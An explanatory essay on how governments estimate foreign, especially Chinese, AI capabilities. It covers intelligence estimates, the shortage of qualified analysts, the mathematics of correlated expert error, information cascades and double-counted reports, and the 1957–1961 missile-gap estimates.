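# How small expert communities shape what governments believe about foreign AI capabilities

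## What governments estimate about foreign AI, and who does the estimating

Governments estimate other countries' artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities, as they do missile capabilities, because they have to make decisions that depend on the answer. An official in Washington may have to decide whether a company can sell advanced chips to China, how much public money to spend on domestic AI, or what to ask for in a negotiation. For each decision, the official wants to know how far ahead or behind the other country is. The usual answer is a *capability gap*, the distance in months between two countries' best AI models.

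Congress may soon want such estimates more often. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to analyze the risks of any license to export AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants it. Few people have the technical knowledge, language skills and access to do this analysis well, and the officials who rely on them can seldom check the result.

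### What there is to estimate

"China's AI" covers the models that Chinese companies have released, the models they have built but not released, their computing power, their researchers, how the army and the economy use AI, and what the leadership intends. Outsiders can see some of these far better than others.

Released models are the easiest to judge. Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and, with enough hardware, run and test. Other models are available only through a website, so outsiders can question them but cannot inspect their parameters. Even open weights do not reveal everything. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warned that their behavior and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

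Companies finish models before releasing them, sometimes long before, and until the release outsiders learn of them only from leaks, sources inside the company, intercepted messages or the company's own public claims. An estimate based on released models therefore describes the recent past. If American and Chinese companies hold back their best models for different lengths of time, the gap between their released models will differ from the gap between their best models.

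Governments can see only part of a foreign country's computing power and talent. Large data centers show up on satellite images, chip makers publish sales, and customs offices count imports, but those records miss smuggled chips and chips rented in third countries. Anyone can count the researchers who publish papers, but it is much harder to learn which few of them know how to run a very large training job.

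Governments have trouble observing how AI is used, even in their own countries. The House committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. Use inside Chinese military units is presumably even harder to track. Intentions are also hard to judge, because the plans governments publish are partly promotional and leaders change their minds.

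A single estimate of the gap in months also covers only one of several races. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Beijing's policy focus and constraints on the industry have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other areas. A country can trail on the strongest model but lead in an area an official cares about more.

Measuring the gap between US and foreign capabilities requires assessing both, but the *intelligence community* (the US agencies that collect and analyze information about other countries, including the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency) is responsible only for the foreign side. Its formal estimates do not directly compare the two, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explained in 2011. The Research Service illustrated the harm with intelligence assessments from late 1990, which predicted that a war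 against Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties. The ground war ended in days. A former Senate staff member complained that the intelligence committee had never received information about American forces and did not know, for instance, that stealth aircraft would take part. In AI, private companies hold most of the information about American capabilities, and a CIA analyst may know less about their unreleased models than a junior employee there. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, provides some of the missing comparison by running Chinese and American models on the same tests.

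### One claim on its way to Congress

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed comparably to the best American models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable (Froman and McGuire 2026, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). A company's claim about its own product is the weakest kind of evidence. Moonshot then posted the weights, which made better evidence possible, and the US and British governments jointly assessed the model. McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, made a more limited claim than Moonshot. He judged K3 likely to be the most capable Chinese model, and the best open-weight one.

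Six days after the launch, Chow (2026) wrote *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, which already took the narrowing for granted and described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

An intelligence analyst who has to write about a model like K3 starts from the same public material and adds whatever comes from *collection*, the gathering of raw information from satellite images, intercepts, human sources and publications. The test scores don't show whether the company has a better model in reserve, how many chips the training took, or where those chips came from. They also don't show whether the company reached this level through its own research or through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This last question matters a great deal to the official who reads the analysis, because Chinese skill is a reason for more American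 spending or tighter chip controls, whereas copying is a reason to guard access to American models.

The analyst's draft then goes to colleagues and other agencies, and if they agree on a text, it becomes a coordinated document. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defense agency CISA issued a warning about distillation. The agencies described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

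By November, policymakers had combined boasts like Moonshot's and warnings like the agencies' into one belief, that China is close to the frontier largely because it copied American models. The House committee listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons Americans adopt Chinese models, and it headed another finding "Much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". An official who remembers only those headings has no figure for how close China is or how much of its progress came from copying.

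### How a National Intelligence Estimate comes about

The most formal coordinated document is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment agreed among the US intelligence agencies. Ford's *Estimative Intelligence* describes it as bringing together "every scrap of evidence" on a question, from the most secret to the fully public. As many as seventeen agencies and departments help draft it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*.

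The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo for members of Congress, sets out the steps:

1. A senior civilian or military policymaker, or a congressional leader, asks for an estimate.
2. A National Intelligence Officer, the senior specialist for that subject on the National Intelligence Council, writes the terms of reference. These fix the questions, the schedule and who drafts what.
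3. Analysts from several agencies write the first text, and the Council criticizes it.
4. Representatives of the agencies go through the whole text line by line and give each key judgment a confidence level.
5. The representatives check the quality of the sources with the people who collected the information.
6. The heads of the agencies, sitting together as a board, approve the result.

CIA officials wanted the agency heads involved from start to finish. In a declassified paper on the process, the CIA argued that their participation helps protect the estimate against pressure from policymakers.

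Under the National Security Act, the National Intelligence Council must include "alternate views held by elements of the intelligence community" in its estimates whenever it considers this appropriate. Traditionally, a dissenting agency put its view in a footnote. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program put differing assessments in the body, where busy readers are more likely to see them. Either way, the main conclusions are the official position of the Director of National Intelligence, though directors do not always believe them. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, wrote in 1987 that his former chief William Casey had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and then given policymakers his own view separately.

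The rule lets an agency dissent in a footnote, but not an analyst whose own agency concurs. An agency without an AI specialist has little basis for dissent, so its agreement makes the estimate look better supported without adding knowledge. Former senior intelligence officials who reviewed the work on Iraq in 2004 found a more general form of this problem. The Congressional Research Service quotes their finding that the drafters are "usually the same analysts from whose work the NIE is drawn", and that little outside opinion enters. That might be tolerable on a subject with hundreds of specialists, but when there are only a handful, the same few people may write the underlying analysis, draft the estimate and review it.

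Technical people have not always wanted to make estimates. Kent recalled in *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* that in the early 1950s some agency representatives with research backgrounds despised estimating as mere speculation.

NIEs are also slow, normally taking several months and sometimes more than a year. In that time, AI companies can release a new model and make an old comparison obsolete. The agencies finished the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons in under a month, and it was badly wrong. Shorter papers are the natural substitute, but they need not include the alternate views that the law provides for in an NIE.

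### A finished belief: the 2026 threat assessment

Any National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI would normally be secret. The public can read the *Annual Threat Assessment*, a report required by law that the National Intelligence Council prepares each year with all the intelligence agencies. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and said it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The agencies added that China is using its talent pool, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread the use of AI at home and abroad.

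The AI section contains little else. It does not estimate the gap in months, name any Chinese company or model, attach a confidence level to either statement, or describe what Chinese companies may be holding back. The same document estimates that more than 3,000 missiles can threaten the United States today and that more than 16,000 will be able to by 2035. Secrecy may explain part of the difference, since the Council offers policymakers more in a classified setting, but missiles are also easier to count than AI capabilities.

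Much of the belief is older than 2026. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three editions and found that the latest covers AI at much greater length than the 2024 and 2025 editions did. But the 2025 edition already described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The published text doesn't show whether the agencies re-examined that judgment or carried it over.

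On March 18, 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Gabbard (2026) condensed the AI judgment further, repeating the sentence about the most capable competitor and the year 2030 almost word for word but leaving out the talent, data and funding that were the reasons for it. She also said, as the AI section does not, that AI adoption at scale would pose risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S."

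### Why so few people can do the work

To judge a Chinese model properly, an analyst needs to understand machine learning well enough to question the claims in a technical paper. The analyst should also read Chinese, because company announcements, job advertisements and engineers' online discussions appear in Chinese first, and needs a security clearance to use secret material. Each requirement rules out most of the people who meet the other two. US agencies grant clearances almost only to US citizens, while many of the people who know both machine learning and Chinese are citizens of China. Analysts with close family in China can expect a slower background check with a less certain outcome.

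Lower government pay shrinks the group further. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal office staff, has a maximum of a little below $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times that.

Nobody has published a count of the US government analysts who work on Chinese AI, or of how many have both the language and the technical training. In April 2026, the Director of National Intelligence disclosed one relevant total, the $81.9 billion requested for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027. The Senate committee repeated that figure in its report on the bill and noted that classification rules out almost any further detail. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2011 that the CIA had more analysts than any other agency, but didn't give a number. The belief that the group is small is therefore an inference from what the job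 demands. The inference seems sound, but any precise figure would be doubtful.

The Senate bill could widen the government's access to expertise in some ways and narrow it in others. It would create a fellowship that temporarily sends intelligence staff to technology companies to gain experience. It would also start a three-year pilot in which the NSA shares threat information with leading AI developers, who employ many of the people best able to interpret it. But the bill would repeal the statutory Foreign Languages Program under the Director of National Intelligence, though language training inside the agencies could continue. It would also bar the Director's office from using certain funds to support analytic work by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments, with exceptions for some governments. This may shut out some outside specialists.

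Machine translation and open-weight models ease the shortage of experts. Translation lets an engineer who doesn't know Chinese read most of a technical report, though it helps less with deciding whom to believe. Testing an open-weight model requires no clearance, so agencies can draw on universities and companies to assess released models. The small group with access to secrets still has to do most of the assessment of unreleased models, military use and intentions.

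### Three ways for a small group to go wrong

A *single point of failure* is one person, team or source whose error becomes the government's error because nobody else can check it. Suppose a ministry has only one analyst who can read Chinese procurement notices. She reads a notice of an order for 20,000 chips and wrongly concludes that the chips have been installed. Her reviewers edit her writing, but none of them can read the notice, so the minister goes into a negotiation with the wrong number.

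*Correlated error* is the tendency of several experts to be wrong in the same direction because they share data, training, assumptions or interests. For example, five analysts in five agencies might each estimate, without consulting one another, when a rival will match the best American model. If all five assume that the rival needs as many chips as an American company would, they could all put the date two years too late. Averaging their estimates would not remove the error, and their agreement would make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

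An *echo* occurs when one claim arrives through several channels and so appears to be independently confirmed. Suppose an engineer tells a journalist that his company has trained a secret model. The journalist prints the story, a think tank cites it, and an allied intelligence service passes on a report from an informant who had read the article. The official now has three documents from three institutions, all based on one engineer's claim. An echo differs from correlated error, in which several real estimates share a flaw, because it contains only one observation. The remedy is to trace each report to its origin before counting it.

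When several institutions agree, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether they relied on the same source. Three agencies signed the distillation warning of September 2026, and the House committee reached a similar finding two months later. The four institutions may each have had separate evidence, or they may all have read the same records from American companies. The public cannot tell which, because the House report has a classified annex.

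## The mathematics of shared error

An official who knew how much the evidence behind several reports overlapped could calculate how strongly their agreement supports what they conclude. Mathematicians and economists have worked out the main cases, most of which need only elementary probability. The results depend heavily on how the experts influence one another, and the number of experts sometimes makes almost no difference.

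### How many opinions ten experts are worth

Suppose n analysts each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of months until a Chinese company matches today's best American model. Each estimate is the true figure plus an error. Assume that nobody is consistently too high or too low, and that everybody's errors are about the same size, measured by the *variance*, σ², which is the average of the squared errors. Assume also that every pair of analysts' errors has the same correlation, r. An r of 0 means that one analyst's error gives no clue to another's, and an r of 1 means that they all make the same mistake.

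The official averages the n estimates. To find the variance of the average, add up the n individual variances, each σ², and then add a term of rσ² for every pair of analysts. Each pair counts twice, so there are n(n − 1) of these terms. Dividing the total by n² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were independent, the average of m estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives

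m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This m is the *effective number of opinions*, the number of fully independent experts who would be as informative as the actual group. The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which called the upper bounds on what dependent sources can provide "remarkably low".

For ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent opinions. Forty such experts are worth about 1.95. As the number of experts grows, the result approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so when r is 0.5 no group can be worth more than two independent experts.

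| Correlation r | 2 experts | 5 experts | 10 experts | 40 experts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 8.16 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Suppose each analyst's estimate is typically off by 12 months. The average of ten independent estimates would typically be off by about 4 months, but if the analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would be off by about 9. Adding thirty more analysts of the same kind would reduce that error by about nine days.

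The same ceiling applies when experts give probabilities instead of estimates of a quantity. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derived the limit of 1/r for a large group of equally good experts and noted that any number of exact copies of one expert are no more accurate than the original.

Analysts' errors correlate largely because the analysts read the same things. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) gives a formula for this, written for teams of AI forecasters, though nothing in it is specific to machines. Each forecaster combines some evidence that everyone has with some that only he or she has. If the two kinds are equally noisy, giving each half the weight produces errors with a correlation of 0.5. Giving the common evidence three quarters of the weight raises the correlation to 0.9, and a group of any size is then worth at most 1.1 independent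 opinions. On a question like what a Chinese company has in reserve, most outside analysts have read the same technical report and the same few news stories, so a weight of three quarters seems plausible.

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Broomell and Budescu tested how overlapping evidence affects agreement. They divided 16 self-described baseball experts into four groups and asked them to judge the worth of unnamed players from a few statistics. The experts' judgments had a correlation of 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most (an average correlation of 0.74 with one another) and 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least (0.27). The groups were tiny, but the ranking matched what the psychologists' model had predicted.

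They also collected earlier measurements of how closely experts agree: 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. The lowest figure they cite, 0.60, comes from 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages. These numbers can't go straight into the formula, which uses the correlation between experts' errors. That correlation may be lower, because two good forecasters agree partly by both being right. But even if it were 0.4, half of a typical 0.8, the ceiling would be 2.5 opinions.

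An expert of a different kind can be worth far more than another of the same kind. If the ten analysts worth 1.8 opinions are joined by one equally good outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the eleven together are worth 2.8, more than any number of insiders could reach. To get the full benefit, the official must give the outsider about 35% of the weight and the ten insiders together the other 65%. If she simply averages the eleven estimates, she gets only 2.2. Broomell and Budescu recount that Robin Hogarth came to a similar view in 1978, finding that a new expert who lowers the group's average correlation can be a better addition than the one with the best individual record.

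### Condorcet's jury theorem and deference

Many intelligence questions have a yes-or-no answer, for instance whether a company has already trained a better model than the one it released. The classic result about such questions is the jury theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group judges independently and has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Then a majority vote is right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

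If three analysts are each independently right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such analysts the majority is right 90% of the time, and with 25 it is right 98% of the time. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) sets out the reverse case, in which each member is right less than half the time and larger groups do worse. If nine analysts are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time.

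Suppose some of the nine analysts, who are each right 70% of the time, copy one respected colleague in the group, who is no better than they are. With one copier, the majority is right 87% of the time. With two it is right 82% of the time, and with three, 75%. With four the figure is 70%, the same as for the colleague alone, because she and her four followers hold five of the nine votes and the other four analysts cannot change the result. It is still 70% if all eight copy her.

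Unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence when analysts defer to one another. If nine independent analysts are each right 70% of the time, they will all give the right answer 4% of the time and all give the wrong one 0.002% of the time. An official who began with even odds and then heard all nine agree could therefore put the odds that they are right at about 2,000 to 1. If eight of them defer to the ninth, the vote is always unanimous, and it is wrong 30% of the time. The eight may have good reasons to defer. An agency with nobody able to judge a technical question has to rely on somebody else, much as US agencies relied on two Army rocket analysts in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

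Correlated errors make unanimous mistakes much more common, even when advisers don't copy one another. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. When the hidden scores that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.2, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions. At a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 66.

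The effective number of opinions describes averages and can mislead when applied to majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with a group whose members sometimes all copy one common signal and otherwise decide independently. Suppose nine analysts copy the signal half the time and decide independently the other half, and that the signal and each independent judgment are right 70% of the time. Any two analysts' judgments then have a correlation of 0.5, so by the formula the nine are worth 1.8 opinions. Yet their majority is right about 80% of the time, because it is right 70% of the time when they copy the signal and about 90% of the time when they decide independently. Two independent analysts who toss a coin when they disagree are right only 70% of the time. An official who asks only how strongly her experts' judgments correlate, and not how they came to agree, can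 therefore underrate them.

Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are also hard to satisfy together, as Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems*. They think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. To illustrate the difficulty, the public evidence about a rival might be fair on 80% of questions and misleading on the other 20%, perhaps because a company has boasted or hidden something. Analysts who work alone might be right 80% of the time when the evidence is fair, but only 30% of the time when it is misleading. Each analyst is then right 70% of the time, as before. But a majority of nine is right about 80% of the time, and so is a majority of a thousand. Adding analysts makes the majority more likely to follow the evidence, even when it is misleading.

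Deferring to opinion leaders can, under certain conditions, raise a group's competence, as Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. He also argues that the presence of such leaders does not easily settle whether the group's judgments are independent. The simplest case of helpful deference is a leader who is more accurate than the others. If nine independent analysts are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 73% of the time. If they all defer to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, they are right 90% of the time.

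People who consult a colleague usually move part of the way toward the colleague's opinion rather than deferring to it completely. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, studied what happens when experts do this before they report to a decision-maker who doesn't know who talked to whom. Suppose ten analysts each make an estimate. Nine of them then average their own estimate with that of the tenth, a well-connected specialist, who averages all ten original estimates. If an official averages the ten revised figures, the specialist's original estimate makes up 46% of the result and each of the others makes up 6%, although the official still sees ten reports.

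If the original errors had a correlation of 0.2, having every analyst consult the same person raises the variance of the official's average by 41%. Ten analysts who would have counted as 3.6 independent opinions then count as 2.5. At a correlation of 0.5 the variance rises by only 13%, because the analysts already shared most of their mistakes. In this model, when every analyst consults the same number of colleagues, the official's average is as accurate as if nobody had talked, and Fernandes shows that this holds whether each consults two others or everyone. The loss comes from everyone consulting the same person, as would happen if every agency called a single specialist on Chinese AI.

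### Information cascades

People can also copy one another when nobody in the group is a recognized authority. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, analyzed decision-makers who choose one after another and can see earlier choices. Each rationally takes those choices into account, since the others may know something. But people then do what others do instead of using their own information, and the group does worse as a result.

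Banerjee illustrated this with 100 people choosing between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favors restaurant A. Ninety-nine of the 100 have private information that B is better, but the one whose information favors A chooses first. The second person's information favors B, but the first person's choice cancels it out, so she follows general opinion and picks A too. Everyone after her faces the same situation, and all 100 eat at the worse restaurant.

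*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named the phenomenon and calculated how often it leads to the wrong answer. In a government version of the model, agencies must say in turn whether a foreign company has a secret, stronger AI model. Both answers are equally likely at the start. Each agency has one private piece of evidence, which points to the truth 70% of the time, and hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

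The first agency goes by its own evidence. If the second agency's evidence agrees with the first answer, it gives the same answer. If its evidence disagrees, the two pieces cancel out and it tosses a coin. Suppose both have said yes. The third agency may have evidence for no, but it can work out that the first agency certainly had evidence for yes and that the second probably did. Taken together, the three pieces give a 57% chance that the answer is yes, so it says yes. It would have said yes whatever its own evidence, so the fourth agency learns nothing from its answer and is in the same position as the third. The fourth agency therefore says yes too, as does every agency after it, in what is called an *information cascade*.

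After two agencies have spoken, there is a 59.5% chance that a cascade on the right answer has begun and a 19.5% chance of one on the wrong answer. The remaining 21% of the time, the two have given different answers, and the third agency decides as if it were first. If this repeats until a cascade begins, the cascade is on the wrong answer 19.5 / 79 of the time, or about 25%. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten agencies is less than one in a thousand.

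So a long line of agencies, each right 70% of the time alone, is right about 75% of the time together. If they had pooled their evidence, a few dozen of them would have been right nearly always. Accuracy is lost because the agencies pass on their answers without the reasons for them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their model with one in which people can see earlier people's evidence. There, a long enough run of contrary evidence eventually changes everyone's mind, whereas in the original model a cascade never reverses without outside information.

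Cascades are fragile, however. Because later answers add no information, agreement among forty agencies is no better evidence than agreement between the first two. A newcomer who understood this and whose own evidence was right more than about 75% of the time would do better to trust it and contradict all forty. A single public release of good data can likewise overturn a consensus that has looked solid for years. In cascade theory, this fragility explains why mass behavior can swing so suddenly. Officials therefore should not take a quick reversal by the experts as a sign that the new evidence was overwhelming.

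Real meetings are messier than the model. People give reasons as well as answers, some speak at the same time, and nobody calculates exact probabilities in their head. Laboratory tests of social influence can examine whether people actually copy each other this way. An official could make cascades less likely with fairly little effort by asking each agency to write down its answer and evidence before hearing the others.

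### Counting one report four times

Hearing a claim repeated can inflate an official's confidence in it even when nobody defers to anyone else. The standard way to update a belief on evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

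In the earlier example, an engineer told a journalist about a secret model. Suppose the official began with even odds, 1 to 1, and that such a story is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The story raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The think tank and the allied service's informant then repeat the story, and an embassy cable repeats the allied report. If the official treats the four documents as independent, she multiplies the odds by three for each, reaching 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%.

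The correct figure is still 75%. Once the article was in print, the think tank would have cited it, the informant would have repeated it and the embassy would have sent its cable whether or not the engineer was telling the truth. The three later documents are equally likely either way, so each should multiply the odds by one. The error matters most when a decision has a threshold. An official who will act only when she is 95% sure should not act on this evidence, but she passes 95% on the third copy if she counts each copy as new evidence.

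Most real documents fall somewhere between pure copies and fully independent evidence. Suppose the allied service had also checked that the engineer really worked on model training, and that this check was 1.5 times as likely to succeed if the claim was true as if it was false. The odds then rise to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. The official should count only what each document adds, so she needs to know what its author had already seen. *Combining Overlapping Information* addresses the general problem of how a decision-maker should combine the views of experts who depend on shared information. Intelligence reports often conceal the information needed for this calculation, because agencies protect their sources by describing them vaguely.

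### When one expert should outweigh four

This section has so far mostly assumed that the analysts in a group are equally good, and a group of equals gains by adding members. Expertise on a narrow technical subject is rarely so even. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1982) looked for the best way to combine the judgments of people with the same goal but different ability. For independent judges and two equally likely answers, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right.

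A person who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 gives her a weight of 2.20. A person who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, which gives a weight of 0.41. Four such people have a combined weight of 1.62, so the one expert should win even when all four disagree with her. Their disagreement still lowers the chance that she is right from 90% to 64%, and it would take six of them to outvote her.

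If the five vote as equals, the majority is right about 79% of the time. Following the expert alone gives 90%, and no other rule does better in this group. A government that replaced one outstanding China specialist with a committee of five that included her could therefore look more careful but become less accurate.

A second outstanding expert changes the result. Shapley and Grofman consider a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following either expert alone gives 90% accuracy, and a simple majority of the five gives 87.7%. The best rule reaches 92.7% by using the weaker members only to break the tie when the two experts disagree, and following the experts when they agree.

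*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* studied how well people estimate the strength of a relationship between two quantities. It found that averaging more experts' estimates improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, and that the greatest improvement came from keeping only the experts who did particularly well individually. The effective-number formula also supports using small groups when errors overlap. At a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5 independent opinions, and no group, however large, is worth more than two. Adding a fourth and a fifth expert raises the figure to 1.67, and in a classified field each new member also needs a clearance and is another person who might leak.

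### What officials do not know

All these results take the correlation and each expert's accuracy as given, but an official knows neither. Ten experts are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, and to 1.2 if it is 0.8. The official can't infer the correlation from the experts' agreement, since they may agree because the answer is clear or because they share a mistake.

An official could in principle learn from past cases how to combine her experts' forecasts. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves how many cases she would need to find a nearly optimal method. That number grows exponentially with the number of experts if they may depend on one another in any way, but stays the same however many experts there are if she knows they are independent. Few questions about foreign AI ever get a definite public answer, so no government is likely to have enough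 cases when its experts may depend on one another.

Shapley and Grofman suggest a rougher method that requires less knowledge. It sorts people into blocs, so that members of one bloc may influence one another but different blocs are nearly independent. Each bloc settles on an answer and counts as a single voter, weighted according to its accuracy. For Chinese AI, the blocs might be the engineers who test open-weight models, the analysts who count chips and data centers, and the officers who handle human sources. An official can identify the blocs by asking who shares evidence with whom, without having to estimate r.

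Finding the 90% expert is harder. Suppose a government has scored twenty analysts on ten questions each, and all of them have a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. A given analyst has about a 5% chance of getting nine or more right by luck, so there is about a 60% chance that at least one of the twenty will. The government could not tell that analyst from a real 90% expert by score alone. A real 90% expert would also get fewer than nine right about a quarter of the time.

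In the group of one 90% expert and four 60% colleagues, an official who follows the wrong person will be right 60% of the time. Trusting one person therefore beats a simple majority vote of the five only if she picks the real expert more than about 62% of the time. She may well fall short of that if she guesses from rank, confidence or fluency in meetings. A long record of scored predictions would help, but the most important questions here, such as what a company has kept unreleased, may take years to resolve, and the analyst may have changed jobs by then.

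## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Outsiders can seldom check a government's secret estimates against the truth, but the CIA has released some 200 documents that let them check American estimates of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which carry nuclear warheads. In late 1957 the US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready to fire by 1960 or 1961, when the United States planned to have no more than 65. People called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. In 1961 the agencies found that the Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs.

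### The estimates

The Soviet government announced in August 1957 that it had tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American agencies had expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961. By December they had moved their estimate up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing note *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

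In *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), the CIA's formal estimate of the same month, the agencies wrote that the Soviet Union would probably start with up to ten missiles and could have 500 two or at most three years later. At the faster pace, it would reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The agencies defined 500 missiles as a "substantial operational capability" and admitted that the number was arbitrary. Their flight evidence came from four launches at the new test range, two of which had put satellites into orbit. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that the test program for a specific ICBM had begun, and the Army's intelligence chief thought the first missile would have a shorter range, but neither attached a dissent to the figure of 500.

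In February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* forecast 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The agencies had begun to count launchers because a missile without a working launch site is no immediate threat. They could not agree on a forecast that August, so *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* described three possible Soviet programs and recorded which one each agency thought closest to the truth. In June 1961, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* lowered the main figure to between 50 and 100. On September 21, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered it to between 10 and 25.

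The table shows how many Soviet launchers each party expected or believed to exist around mid-1961. The August 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate of | Main figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | no dissent | no dissent |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
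| August 1960 | 150 (CIA) | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | a few |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | no dissent |

### How many there were

The usual figure for Soviet ICBM launchers in 1960 and 1961 is four. It appears in a once-secret history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. They give four launchers in mid-1960, four in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. But Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960.

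The different dates cannot explain this, since Parkinson and Potter already count four launchers in mid-1960. The figures of two and four probably measure different things. In September 1961 the agencies thought the smallest possible force was a few launchers, divided between the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and one operational site, perhaps Plesetsk in northern Russia. If two of the four launchers were at the test range, both figures could be right. This is a guess, since none of these sources explains the difference. Either way, the forecast of February 1960 was far too high, by a factor of at least 35 if the true number was four and at least 70 if it was two.

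### Good data on tests, little on deployment

American analysts knew a good deal about how the Soviet missile flew. They tracked its test flights by radar and intercepted its radio signals, and CIA scientists used this data to work out the size and weight of a weapon no American had seen. In 1959 the Hyland panel, a group of American missile experts who advised the Director of Central Intelligence, correctly estimated the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead's at 6,000 pounds.

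The analysts knew far less about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, or where it was putting them, than about the missiles' testing and performance. Sherman Kent, who ran the board that produced the national estimates, discussed this in a note he dictated in February 1961, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He thought the agencies stood on "reasonably firm ground" on testing and performance, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt that the agencies had to give them because no other threat to the United States was as serious.

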